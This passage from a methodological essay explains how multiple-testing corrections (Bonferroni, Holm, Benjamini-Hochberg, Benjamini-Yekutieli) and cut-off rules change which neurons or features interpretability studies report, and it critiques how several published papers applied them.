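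The test also needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni with separate permutation p-values. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.001, however many features there are.

The first condition is that scores are comparable across neurons. Otherwise, the neurons with the largest activations produce nearly every maximum, and the others can hardly pass. Correlations meet this condition, but raw differences of means do not. The second condition, subset pivotality, is that the null distribution of the unresponsive neurons' scores does not depend on whether other neurons respond. For neurons fixed in advance, this holds if the unresponsive ones jointly carry no information about the label. *GLOW* (2026), which builds regions from an image's voxels and then tests them, is not guaranteed to meet the second condition, because a real effect influences which regions it builds. *GLOW*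 reports violations in its experiments when the effects were strong. *ARM* (2026), which identifies the coordinates of a data series that changed, offers Holm's procedure as a fallback that makes no assumption about dependence but has slightly less power.

### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR, the expected share of false findings in the list. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the hypotheses with ranks 1 to k. In the example, the fifth p-value, 0.024, is below 5 × 0.05/10 = 0.025, and no later p-value is below its own threshold, so BH rejects the first five hypotheses. BH can also reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the fourth p-value had been 0.022 instead of 0.018, it would have been above its threshold of 0.020, but BH would still have rejected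 the fourth hypothesis because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

At a threshold of 0.024, ten unresponsive neurons would produce 0.24 false positives on average. Five neurons pass, so the estimated share of false positives among them is at most 0.24/5, or 4.8%. BH chooses the loosest threshold at which this estimate is at most α. If the tests are independent, the FDR is at most α times the share of tested neurons that are unresponsive. The guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value for one unresponsive neuron never makes small p-values for the other neurons less likely.

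The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) works under any dependence between the tests. It runs BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For the ten tests here, this sum is 2.93, and BY rejects only one hypothesis. The thresholds for the six p-values below 0.05 are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
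| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| Rejected | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

For 32,768 features, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32,768 is 10.97, so BY is about 11 times stricter than BH. If nothing is known about the dependence between tests, BH at a nominal 5% guarantees only that the FDR is at most 55%. BY's threshold is looser than Bonferroni's only from the eleventh finding onwards, so if BY selects ten features or fewer, Bonferroni selects all of them too and has the stronger guarantee.

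*Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (2025) notes that researchers rarely use BY, partly because they believe it loses too much power. The full correction is known to be necessary only under strong, unusual correlations that statisticians constructed for the purpose. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, does use BY because its tests are dependent.

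### What correlated neurons do to BH

Neurons are often strongly correlated. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons involved in fabricating references, found that the scores of neighbouring neurons were so highly correlated that selecting neurons directly was unstable.

Even where BH's guarantee holds, correlation can make a single list unreliable. For example, a layer might have 4,096 neurons, of which 100 respond strongly to sentiment and the other 3,996 are exact copies of one unresponsive neuron. The copies share a p-value, which is above 0.05 in 95% of studies. In those studies, BH selects only the 100 responsive neurons. In the other 5%, it selects every neuron in the layer, and 98% of the list is false. The FDR is 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%, which satisfies the guarantee, but the false share in any single study is either 0% or 98%.

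The guarantee is less certain when correlations are negative or when tests are two-sided, meaning they can detect differences in either direction, as the film test can. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) cites another 2026 paper showing that BH can fail to control the FDR for correlated two-sided tests, even when the scores have a joint normal distribution.

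*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) compared BH and BY in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The task was to identify which of the program's inputs its own actions affect, among decoys that imitate the real ones. Over 60 runs, an average of 8.7% of BH's findings were false, against a nominal 5%, while none of BY's were. The paper attributes the excess to dependence between the tests. BY's success doesn't confirm that explanation, because a stricter threshold would also have removed false findings if the p-values had been too small.

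In other studies, the choice between BH and BY changes little. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether the company that built a language model predicts how the model behaves when a user pushes back, using 17 codes for behaviours such as warning the user. Across 60 models, 65 of the 136 pairs of codes were negatively correlated, partly because a model that holds its position can't also give in. The researchers therefore used BY, which left six codes significant, while BH would have left seven. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which tests links within neural representations, compared four corrections. All four admitted the same groups, so the researchers used Bonferroni from then on. BY loses few findings when real effects are large, and a researcher can check how many it loses by running both procedures on the same p-values.

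### Corrections in studies of neurons

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made early use of the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure on groups of neurons in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They divided image-recognition networks into groups with a clustering algorithm, then ranked each group against 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. One measure was importance, or how much accuracy the network loses without the group. Three others measured coherence, or how consistently the group's neurons respond to the same features. Combining the ranks of all groups gave 80 p-values for different networks, clustering methods and measures. Forty passed, so the BH threshold was 40 × 0.05/80, or 0.025. Nineteen of the 40 were for importance.

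BH is also valid under positive dependence, so Hod and colleagues are too strict when they write that it "relies on all experiments being independent". Their own results are still open to question, because most of the networks each appear in 16 of the 80 tests. The main results don't depend on the assumption, though, because when the corrections are applied to the published p-values, BY keeps 35 of the 40 findings and Bonferroni keeps 33.

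In *Statistical Tuning of Artificial Neural Network*, AL Mohamad, Bevrani and Haydari (2024) proposed testing each hidden neuron of a small network against each output. Even a network with 20 hidden neurons and three outputs needs 60 tests. If no neuron were linked to any output, an average of three tests would still be significant at an uncorrected level of 0.05.

More recent studies test far more neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) compared the activations of 98,304 neurons on original and AI-written prose, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.001/98,304, or about 0.00000001. It then ranked the neurons by effect size and kept the top 500, a cutoff the researchers chose, for detailed analysis. Because every neuron was tested on the same texts, the largest effects generally have the smallest p-values, so the correction would have changed the list only if fewer than about 500 neurons had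 passed.

A correction can also be invalid if it covers only neurons that were selected using the same data. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons linked to parts of speech. It first selects the neurons that appear most often among the important ones for each part of speech, then tests whether each neuron's number of appearances differs between parts of speech and keeps those with p-values below a threshold. A neuron that appeared often for nouns by chance is more likely to pass this test, because the selection used the same counts. A valid correction would have to include every neuron that could have been selected.

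A corrected list of neurons is not very informative when most neurons pass. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) revisits an analysis of 5,120 neurons in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B, a language model. The original analysis correlated each neuron with two measures of how difficult a planning problem is. After an FDR correction at 0.05, it labelled 2,629 neurons (51% of the layer) as selective for one measure and 2,343 (46%) as selective for the other. These correlations may well differ from zero, but a property that about half the layer has doesn't identify neurons that specialise in planning.

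Researchers have not yet agreed on how to correct for many tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as one contribution that statisticians could still make.

### Corrections in studies of behaviour

Studies of behaviour usually involve fewer tests, but the choice of correction can matter more. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) examined how three language models explain people's successes and failures. Each prompt describes a person of a given gender and nationality, race or religion, and offers four explanations: effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. The score is the probability of the first two minus that of the last two. They tested whether the average score differs from zero for each combination of identity, scenario and outcome, and corrected separately for each model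 and social dimension.

| Model | Dimension | Tests | Uncorrected | BH | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Nationality | 600 | 478 | 472 | 372 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | Race | 240 | 193 | 191 | 165 |
| Qwen-32B | Nationality | 600 | 477 | 470 | 381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nationality | 300 | 256 | 252 | 219 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Religion | 240 | 214 | 214 | 203 |

Across all nine groups of tests, 2,412 of 2,940 results were significant without a correction, 2,391 with BH and 2,015 with Holm. BH removed less than 1% of the significant results because its threshold rises with the number of findings. For Aya and nationality, 472 of 600 results passed BH, so the threshold was 472/600 × 0.05, or 0.039, which is hardly stricter than 0.05. Holm stopped at 0.05/228, or 0.0002. A researcher who wants to describe the overall pattern can use BH's list and expect about 5% or less of it to be false.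 A researcher who wants to accuse a particular model of treating a particular group in a particular way needs the FWER guarantee, which 100 of the 472 findings for Aya and nationality don't have.

The null hypothesis has a problem that neither correction addresses. A score of zero means that the model favours internal and external explanations equally. If a model credited everyone's success to effort, regardless of identity, every test for success could be significant even though the model had no bias. Evidence of bias has to come from differences between identities, which Raj and colleagues also report but these tests do not measure.

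Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applied BH to 18 tests, covering three interventions on sycophancy in each of six models. He had identified a set of attention heads in each model that were important both for agreeing with a user's false belief and for judging statements false. The interventions were mean-ablation, which replaces these heads' outputs with their averages; projection ablation, which removes the direction in the activations associated with sycophancy; and activation patching, which copies in the heads' activations from another run. Fourteen of the 18 tests had BH-adjusted p-values below 0.05.

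The four exceptions were mean-ablation on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, and projection ablation on Qwen3-8B. Pandey explains that Qwen3-8B already agreed with the user every time, so its rate of agreement could not rise. In Llama-3.1-70B, the heads made up only 1.1% of the total, and he suggests that other heads compensated. For Llama-3.3-70B, he cites the low initial rate of agreement, 3.5%. This last explanation is less convincing, because projection ablation raised the same rate by 27 percentage points, so there was room for an increase.

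The count of 14 also depends on the correction. The adjusted p-values for activation patching were 0.023 on Qwen3-8B and 0.017 on Llama-3.1-70B. Neither result would be significant under Holm or BY, which would leave 12 of 18 tests significant and none of the three methods significant for Qwen3-8B. Setting the heads' outputs to zero changed Qwen3-8B's agreement rate by 61 points, but that fourth method was not part of the 18 tests.

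### Which tests belong to one family

For each correction, the researcher must say which tests it covers. A useful rule is to include every test whose result could have become the finding. That set of tests depends on the claim, as the following table shows for the most common choices in work on neural networks.

| What the study varies | Belongs in one family when | Can stay separate when |
|---|---|---|
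| Neurons or features | The researcher reports whichever ones pass | She named one neuron in advance |
| Layers | She claims that some layer contains sentiment neurons | Each layer answers its own question, and she reports all of them |
| Concepts | She reports whichever concepts a neuron matches | She chose one concept in advance |
| Models | She claims that at least one model is biased | Each model gets its own full report |
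| Prompts | Each prompt has its own p-value | The prompts are the observations in a single test |
| Analysis variants | She reports the variant that worked best | A neuron has to pass under every variant |

The last entry needs no correction because an unresponsive neuron that must pass several tests at the 0.05 level passes all of them at most 5% of the time.

Researchers often correct within each layer and then report findings from the whole network. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* states that if the FWER is α in each of L layers, the overall FWER can be as high as Lα. For 12 layers at 0.05, the bound is 0.60, and the actual rate would be 0.46 if no neuron responded and the layers were independent. To prevent this, researchers can divide α among the layers, which gives each of the 12 layers about 0.0042 if the shares are equal.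 A researcher who expects sentiment neurons in the middle layers can give those layers larger shares, provided she decides this before seeing the results.

A different drawback of pooling all layers in one BH analysis is that every finding in some layers can be false. Suppose a network has 12 layers of 4,096 neurons, and one layer has 1,000 strongly responsive neurons while the others have none. The many findings in that layer raise the p-value threshold for the entire network to about 0.001. On average, about four neurons in each of the other layers then pass by chance. About 5% of the full list is false, as intended, but every finding outside the responsive layer is false. A claim about a specific layer therefore needs a correction within that layer.

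Papers differ in which tests they group into one family for correction. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all tests of one model. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) applies a false discovery rate correction to the comparisons within each figure, so moving a panel from one figure to another could change its corrected p-values. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* corrects across its neurons, concepts and two scores, but not across its four prediction tasks.

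*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) ran 144 tests but applied Bonferroni in families of six, one for each model and segment of layers. This gave a threshold of 0.0083, whereas correcting across all 144 tests would have given 0.00035. With 24 such families, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71% if the families were independent and no effect were real. The paper reports that Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) would have changed only four of the 144 results. That count needs checking, because one of the four has a listed p-value of 0.051, which BH at 0.05 cannot reject.

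*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked four language models to answer exam questions in 18 subjects while playing people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types. Of 720 pairwise comparisons, five were significant without a correction and two with Bonferroni. For the correction, the researchers counted only the pairs within each type of persona, because they did not want to compare across types. Read literally, this means multiplying p-values by one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrant type. Their reason justifies correcting each type separately, but not ignoring the 72 combinations of model and subject. Even the five uncorrected findings are far fewer than the 36 expected by chance at the 0.05 level if the tests had their nominal error rate, so the study provides little evidence of differences in exam accuracy.

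### Comparisons that nobody counts

Some comparisons happen before the first test, when researchers choose what to study. In one project on GPT-2, an early language model, researchers found a neuron that helps the model predict "an" instead of "a". They used prompts in which the next word depended on whether the text was about an apple or a lemon, and swapped activations between prompts to measure each neuron's effect on the prediction. In a forum discussion of the work, a reader asked how they had chosen this task and why they had not studied "this" and "that", for example. The reader wrote that the choice seemed convenient and could be the result of p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked.

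The researchers replied that they had no particular reason. It was the first task they looked at, in a project that began at a 48-hour hackathon, and they continued because they found a single-neuron mechanism exciting. They also pointed out that the swapping experiment showed the neuron's importance only for that prompt, so they had also examined its activations on a larger dataset and its output weights.

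If the reply is accurate, there were no uncounted tasks. If the researchers had tried 20 pairs of words and published the pair with the most striking neuron, the family of tests would have been 20 times larger, but the write-up could have looked the same. Without a record of the tasks tried, readers have to trust the researchers' account. There may also be selection across teams. According to the reply, this team carried on because its first result was exciting, and other teams whose first task showed nothing may never have written it up. No correction within a single paper can account for those unpublished results.

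Publishing every test, including the failures, is a partial safeguard. *Conduct Under Pressure* reports all 17 of its behaviour codes because showing only the six that passed would mean selecting results by the same p-values used to test them.

### Whether exploratory scans need a correction

The main argument for leaving exploratory work uncorrected is that a false candidate wastes one follow-up experiment, whereas a researcher may never look again at a responsive neuron that a strict threshold removed. Researchers can also disagree about which tests belong in the family, so the corrected p-value depends partly on convention.

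Correcting for many tests can discard real effects. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested how different kinds of edits to a prompt relate to a language model's performance in five types of reasoning task. Of 60 tests, 11 were significant at 0.05, and two remained significant after BH correction. On average, at most three of the 60 would be significant by chance, so some of the nine that BH removed are probably real. Gong and Wen keep these nine in a separate exploratory tier and state that such results do not support conclusions on their own.

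Such labels are easily lost in a summary. Both results that survived correction concern sequential reasoning, such as tracking a list of operations. But the paper's abstract lists mathematics and multi-step questions first among its findings, and the pattern for those in these 60 tests is uncorrected. A reader of the abstract could not tell which findings belong to which tier.

The argument about follow-up work also weakens as the number of tests grows. In the earlier example, 100 of 4,096 neurons responded to positive reviews. An uncorrected scan at 0.05 gave 280 candidates on average, 80 of them responsive, which means 3.5 follow-up experiments for each responsive neuron. BH at a lenient FDR of 20% would give about 51 candidates, 41 of them responsive, or 1.25 experiments for each. The uncorrected list contains 39 more responsive neurons, so it is the better choice if a follow-up takes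 a second of computing time. If each follow-up takes a person an afternoon, finding those 39 would take 229 more afternoons.

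## How the cut-off changes which units are reported

Corrections determine how small a p-value must be. Many studies of neural networks select units by other rules, such as a minimum score or a rank in the top 1%, and each rule produces a different list from the same table of neurons.

### Level, size and rank

A significance level limits false positives for a single test or, with a correction, for the whole list of tests. Very weak associations can still pass.

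Requiring a minimum effect, such as a correlation of at least 0.1, ensures that every listed neuron reached that value in the sample. It does not control the error rate, because an unresponsive neuron can reach the minimum by chance when there are few reviews.

A rank cut-off, such as the top 1%, fixes only the length of the list. Suppose a researcher ranks 32,768 features by their correlation with a label over 2,000 reviews, and none of the features is related to the label. She still gets a list of 328 features. Their correlations will be stronger than about 0.058, with uncorrected p-values below about 0.01, and the strongest will be about 0.09. If 2,000 features are related to the label, the same rule leaves out at least 1,672 of them.

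| Cut-off | What it guarantees | If no unit has an effect | With more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance level | A limit on false positives | A few units pass, or usually none with an FWER correction | Weaker and weaker effects pass |
| Minimum effect | Every listed unit reached the minimum in this sample | The list shrinks towards zero as inputs are added | The list settles on units whose true effect exceeds the minimum |
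| Rank | The length of the list | The list is as long as ever | The length stays the same and the order becomes more reliable |

Rank cut-offs can also make two lists look related. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each of the two classes of IMDb reviews. The lists overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for two random lists of this length. The researchers read the overlap as a sign that single neurons encode several concepts, but a neuron that is strongly active on all text will be near the top of both lists whether or not it responds to sentiment.

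### An overlap score of 0.04

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the best-known minimum effect, in research on image networks. It compared each unit with about 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, textures and colours, that were marked in a large set of images. Each unit's mask covers the 0.5% of image locations where the unit was most active. The unit's score for a concept is the area shared by the mask and the concept, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the score is above 0.04.

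*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this cut-off surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. Even in ResNet, which they found the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass. The best examples they show score about 0.30, while a unit that locates airplanes in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scores 0.09.

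The scale of the score weakens this criticism. If a concept covers a share q of the image area and the unit is unrelated to it, the expected score is about 0.005q / (0.005 + q − 0.005q), which is never above 0.005. A score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the average expected by chance. The small mask also limits how high a score can be, which makes a single cut-off of 0.04 lenient for small objects but impossible to meet for large regions. For a concept that covers a quarter of the area, the highest possible score is 0.005 / 0.25, or 0.02, so no unit could pass as its detector.

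Bau and colleagues also provide a baseline for the count. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, replacing each unit with a random mixture of them. At the same cut-off, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A mixture of units can also respond to a concept, so the remaining 20% is not a false-positive rate.

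According to Bau and colleagues, changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the cut-off and the claim. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) uses a cut-off of 0.04 for networks that read chest X-rays, on the grounds that only the comparison between networks matters. It finds more detectors, and more kinds of detector, in networks first trained on another X-ray collection.

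Comparing networks by their number of detectors depends on their order staying the same across cut-offs, which has to be checked on each new dataset. For example, if one network has 30 units above 0.04 and 10 above 0.08, and another has 20 and 15, the first has more detectors at the lower cut-off but fewer at the higher one.

### With enough text, almost every neuron is significant

A neuron whose activation has a correlation of 0.01 with the sentiment label accounts for 0.01% of the variation in the label. If the activations follow bell curves and half of the reviews are positive, its AUC is 0.506, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

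The standard error of a small correlation over n independent inputs is about 1/√n, so a neuron's correlation of 0.01 is z = 0.01 × √n standard errors from zero. With 100,000 inputs, z is about 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0016. With a million, z is 10, and the neuron passes a Bonferroni correction for a network of any realistic size.

A neuron in a trained network is unlikely to have a correlation of exactly zero with sentiment. Positive and negative reviews differ slightly in length, punctuation and topic, and a neuron that responds to any of these will correlate somewhat with sentiment. Suppose the true correlations in a layer of 4,096 neurons follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected share of significant neurons then depends mostly on the amount of text.

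| Independent inputs | Significant at 0.05, uncorrected | Significant at 0.05 with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 83% |

In every row, the same 1.2% of neurons have a true correlation stronger than 0.05. Two researchers could both apply the correction properly to this layer, yet one could report a single sentiment neuron and the other more than 3,000 because they used different amounts of text. These numbers apply to independent inputs, so a million tokens from a few thousand reviews would be equivalent to a much smaller sample.

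A significance level therefore also sets a minimum observed effect, which falls as the number of inputs grows. At the uncorrected 0.05 level, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.062 to pass with 1,000 inputs, but only stronger than 0.002 with a million. In a small study, this minimum exaggerates the effects that pass. The film neuron from earlier has a true difference of 0.06 between positive and negative reviews. With 100 reviews of each kind, it passes only if the observed difference is at least 0.139, more than twice the true one.

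### A case where the cut-off hardly mattered

The choice of cut-off matters little if few units are near it. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Michael Bleher studied two hand-built networks, with seven and eight internal neurons, that classify points by their quadrant of a plane. He gradually suppressed a group of neurons by moving the input, then tested whether another neuron's activation changed. If it did, he recorded the group and the affected neuron as a simplex, which is an edge for two neurons, a triangle for three, and so on. All the simplices for one set of inputs form a complex.

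Bleher built 20,160 complexes from eight combinations of network and quadrant, varying the number of inputs, the minimum effect, the significance level and the correction. With 512 inputs and his standard settings, the p-values of accepted and rejected candidates were several orders of magnitude apart. The thresholds for Bonferroni, BH, BY and no correction all fell in this gap, so the choice between them made no difference.

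The significance level made no difference with 512 inputs either. With 128 inputs, levels of 0.01 and 0.05 still gave the same result for all eight complexes, but a level of 0.001 removed four simplices from one of them. The number of inputs mattered more. With 64 inputs, only two complexes were complete. With eight inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2⁸, or 0.0039, which is below an uncorrected level of 0.01 but above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00018 for the 56 ordered pairs in the larger network.

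The paper's main text is worded more cautiously than the result for 512 inputs. It reports that the correction sometimes removes edges, with considerable effects on larger simplices. Larger simplices are affected because Bleher tests a group only if all the smaller groups within it have passed, so losing one edge also rules out every triangle that contains it. Cluster-forming thresholds in brain imaging, which determine which neighbouring voxels are tested together, can have similar indirect effects.

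Requiring a minimum effect, even a small one, made the largest difference. Any minimum from 0.001 to 0.2 standard deviations of the affected neuron's activation gave the same simplices, between 6 and 16 per complex. With no minimum, there were between 28 and 90 per complex, and two complexes were still growing as the number of inputs rose from 256 to 512.

This stability may not carry over to larger networks. Bleher varied the cut-offs only on networks he had built by hand, in which a neuron either takes part in a computation or does not. A trained network with thousands of neurons probably has many weak effects, which could fill the gap between accepted and rejected candidates.

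### Choosing language neurons by percentile

Some neurons in multilingual language models behave differently for one language than for others. LAPE, the earlier, entropy-based method for finding them, measures how often each neuron has a positive activation in each language. It scales these frequencies to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which is zero for a neuron active in only one language and highest for a neuron equally active in all. It then selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B have the same number of neurons, so LAPE selects exactly 4,587 in each, regardless of how specialised either model is.

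*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of activations, including negative values. For each neuron, the method measures how much the distributions of each pair of languages overlap, then splits seven languages into the two groups that are easiest to tell apart. It selects the neuron if every pair of languages from different groups overlaps by no more than a limit. The limit is a percentile P of the overlaps in the model, so the degree of separation it requires varies between models.

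To test the selected neurons, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations on one language with the average from the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Selectivity is the drop in performance on the target languages divided by the drop on the rest. For SmolLM3-3B, a small multilingual model, they varied the percentile and gave LAPE the same number of neurons each time.

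| Percentile P | Neurons selected | Damage to target languages | Selectivity | Selectivity of LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3,885 | 0.403 | 145.8 | 10.3 |
| 3% | 7,336 | 0.322 | 88.7 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 12,444 | 0.294 | 69.4 | 8.1 |

Loosening the percentile more than triples the length of the list and halves its selectivity, although the researchers conclude that the choice of percentile matters little. Their conclusion does hold for the comparison with LAPE, whose selectivity is about 9 to 14 times lower at every percentile tested. Part of the fall in selectivity comes from averaging, because a looser percentile admits more neurons shared by three languages, which do little damage, while the damage from single-language neurons rises from 1.47 to 1.64. Selectivity is also a ratio that is sensitive to small changes in its denominator, the damage to other languages, which is only 0.003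 to 0.004.

The choice of score changes the list more than the percentile does. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, but only 989 were on both lists. On Wikipedia text, the shared neurons had a selectivity of 203, compared with 75 for those found only by the new method and 5 for those found only by LAPE. Three other ways of comparing two distributions that ignore the scale of the activations gave nearly the same list as the overlap measure. With two that depend on the scale, only about half of the combined list was shared.

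A later variant of LAPE, which also gives higher scores to neurons that are active very often in at least one language, is a stronger entropy-based competitor than LAPE. With equal numbers of neurons, the new method's selectivity on Llama-3.1-8B is only 1.1 to 1.9 times higher than this variant's. The advantage also depends on the intervention. Replacing the activations of the new method's English neurons with the average from other languages caused damage of 1.47, but setting them to zero caused only 0.011. Many of these neurons have activations near or below zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little.

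A percentile cut-off would select neurons even in a model without language neurons, so the damage from shifting the selected neurons has to be compared with a control. The researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this caused about 1% as much damage and harmed all languages equally. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the selection, but the control doesn't show that any particular percentile is the right cut-off.

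### Significant in layer 5 but not in layer 6

Researchers often compare units by whether they pass the significance cut-off. Vanhove (2014) observes in *Assessing differences of significance* that both students and experienced researchers draw substantial conclusions from an effect that is significant in one condition and not in another. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 separates positive from negative reviews by 0.10 standard deviations, and one in layer 6 separates them by 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.04. The p-values are 0.012 and 0.32, so only the first neuron is significant. These results do not establish that the model represents sentiment in layer 5 and has dropped it by layer 6.

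The difference between the two effects is 0.06. If the estimates came from separate sets of reviews, the standard error of this difference would be √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, and its p-value would be 0.29. The data would be consistent with two equally responsive neurons. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that even large changes in significance can reflect small changes in the underlying effect, so the problem is not only that the 0.05 line is arbitrary. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, whose results differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

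The remedy, in a summary of Gelman and Stern's argument, is to test the significance of the difference. In a network, both neurons usually process the same reviews, so their errors are correlated and the standard error of the difference becomes

√(s₅² + s₆² − 2ρs₅s₆),

where s₅ and s₆ are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the estimates. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error is 0.025 and the p-value is 0.018, so the same two effects now do differ significantly. The researcher can't tell from the two original p-values which case she is in.

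If the score is a difference between averages, she can divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, subtract the layer 6 value from the layer 5 value for every review, and test whether the result differs between positive and negative reviews. If the score is an AUC or a probe's accuracy, she can resample the reviews with replacement many times, recompute both layers' scores each time, and form an interval for their difference. Shuffling the labels would not test her null hypothesis that the two layers are equally strongly linked to sentiment, because it simulates a network in which neither layer is linked to it. If she chose layers 5 and 6 because they looked the most different of 12 layers, the family of tests contains all 66 pairs.

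Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that only BERT's middle layers significantly beat random networks on parts of speech, but this doesn't show that they were better than its other layers.

### Alternatives to a single cut-off

A researcher can report the scores of all neurons, with intervals, instead of only those that passed the cut-off. Readers can then estimate the typical size of the true effects from the spread of the scores, even if no neuron is significant. With 2,000 independent reviews, chance alone gives correlations a standard deviation of about 0.022. If the observed correlations in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.030, the true ones have a standard deviation of about √(0.030² − 0.022²), or 0.02. Most effects in the layer are therefore tiny, which readers couldn't learn from a count of significant neurons.

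A researcher can also plot the number of findings, or their effect, against the cut-off. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with autoencoder features as places where a language model stores facts. They first switched off all units whose activation exceeded a set fraction of the highest activation. Features from the output of the model's layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of neurons. They then switched units off in order of activation, so that the result did not depend on a preset threshold. The first feature alone lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of the first neuron. Features had the larger effect in both tests, but by a margin that depended on how many units were switched off.

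The researcher can also change the null hypothesis. She chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, such as 0.05, and tests whether the true correlation is stronger than that, rather than whether it is zero. An observed correlation of 0.06 passes over 100,000 inputs, where it is 3.2 standard errors above 0.05, but fails over 1,000 inputs, where it is only 0.3 standard errors above. A neuron with a correlation of 0.01 fails however much text she collects. She can then apply BH or Bonferroni to the p-values as usual.

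Bleher's test includes a minimum effect, which is why his complexes stopped growing once he had enough inputs. Simply dropping neurons whose observed correlation is below 0.05 is weaker, because a neuron whose true correlation is exactly 0.05 would be kept about half the time.

The smallest effect that counts needs its own justification. Haider and colleagues wanted to show that neuron activations roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. With enough data, a test of exact normality would reject it for almost every neuron, so they allowed the cumulative distribution to deviate from a normal one by up to 0.1. Close to 100% of neurons met this standard, but a flat distribution would too, since it deviates by only about 0.057. Their figures for kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, provide better evidence. The averages are at or above the normal value of 3, while a flat distribution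 has a kurtosis of 1.8.

The researcher should fix any cut-off rule before she sees the results. If she tries a level of 0.01, a minimum correlation of 0.05 and the top 1%, then keeps the list that looks best, none of the guarantees in the first table of this section holds for the rule she reports. Reusing a published value such as 0.04 prevents this tuning, even if the value has no strong justification on the new data.

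### Fixed cut-offs as rules for decisions

Some uses of a list require a yes-or-no decision about every neuron or feature. An engineer has to decide which neurons to remove from a model, and a team with time to inspect 50 features has to choose 50. A rank cut-off is the right rule for that team because the team needs to control the length of the list.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* defends fixed cut-offs by comparing them to the voting age. The fact that someone one day short of 18 hardly differs from an 18-year-old is no argument against having an age limit. In the comments, one reader proposes giving young people a partial vote that grows with age, and another replies that a single line is easier to administer and check. Similarly, a researcher who combines evidence from many neurons can weight each neuron by the strength of its evidence and needs no cut-off, but a published rule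 for which neurons count as findings is easier to check if it uses a cut-off.

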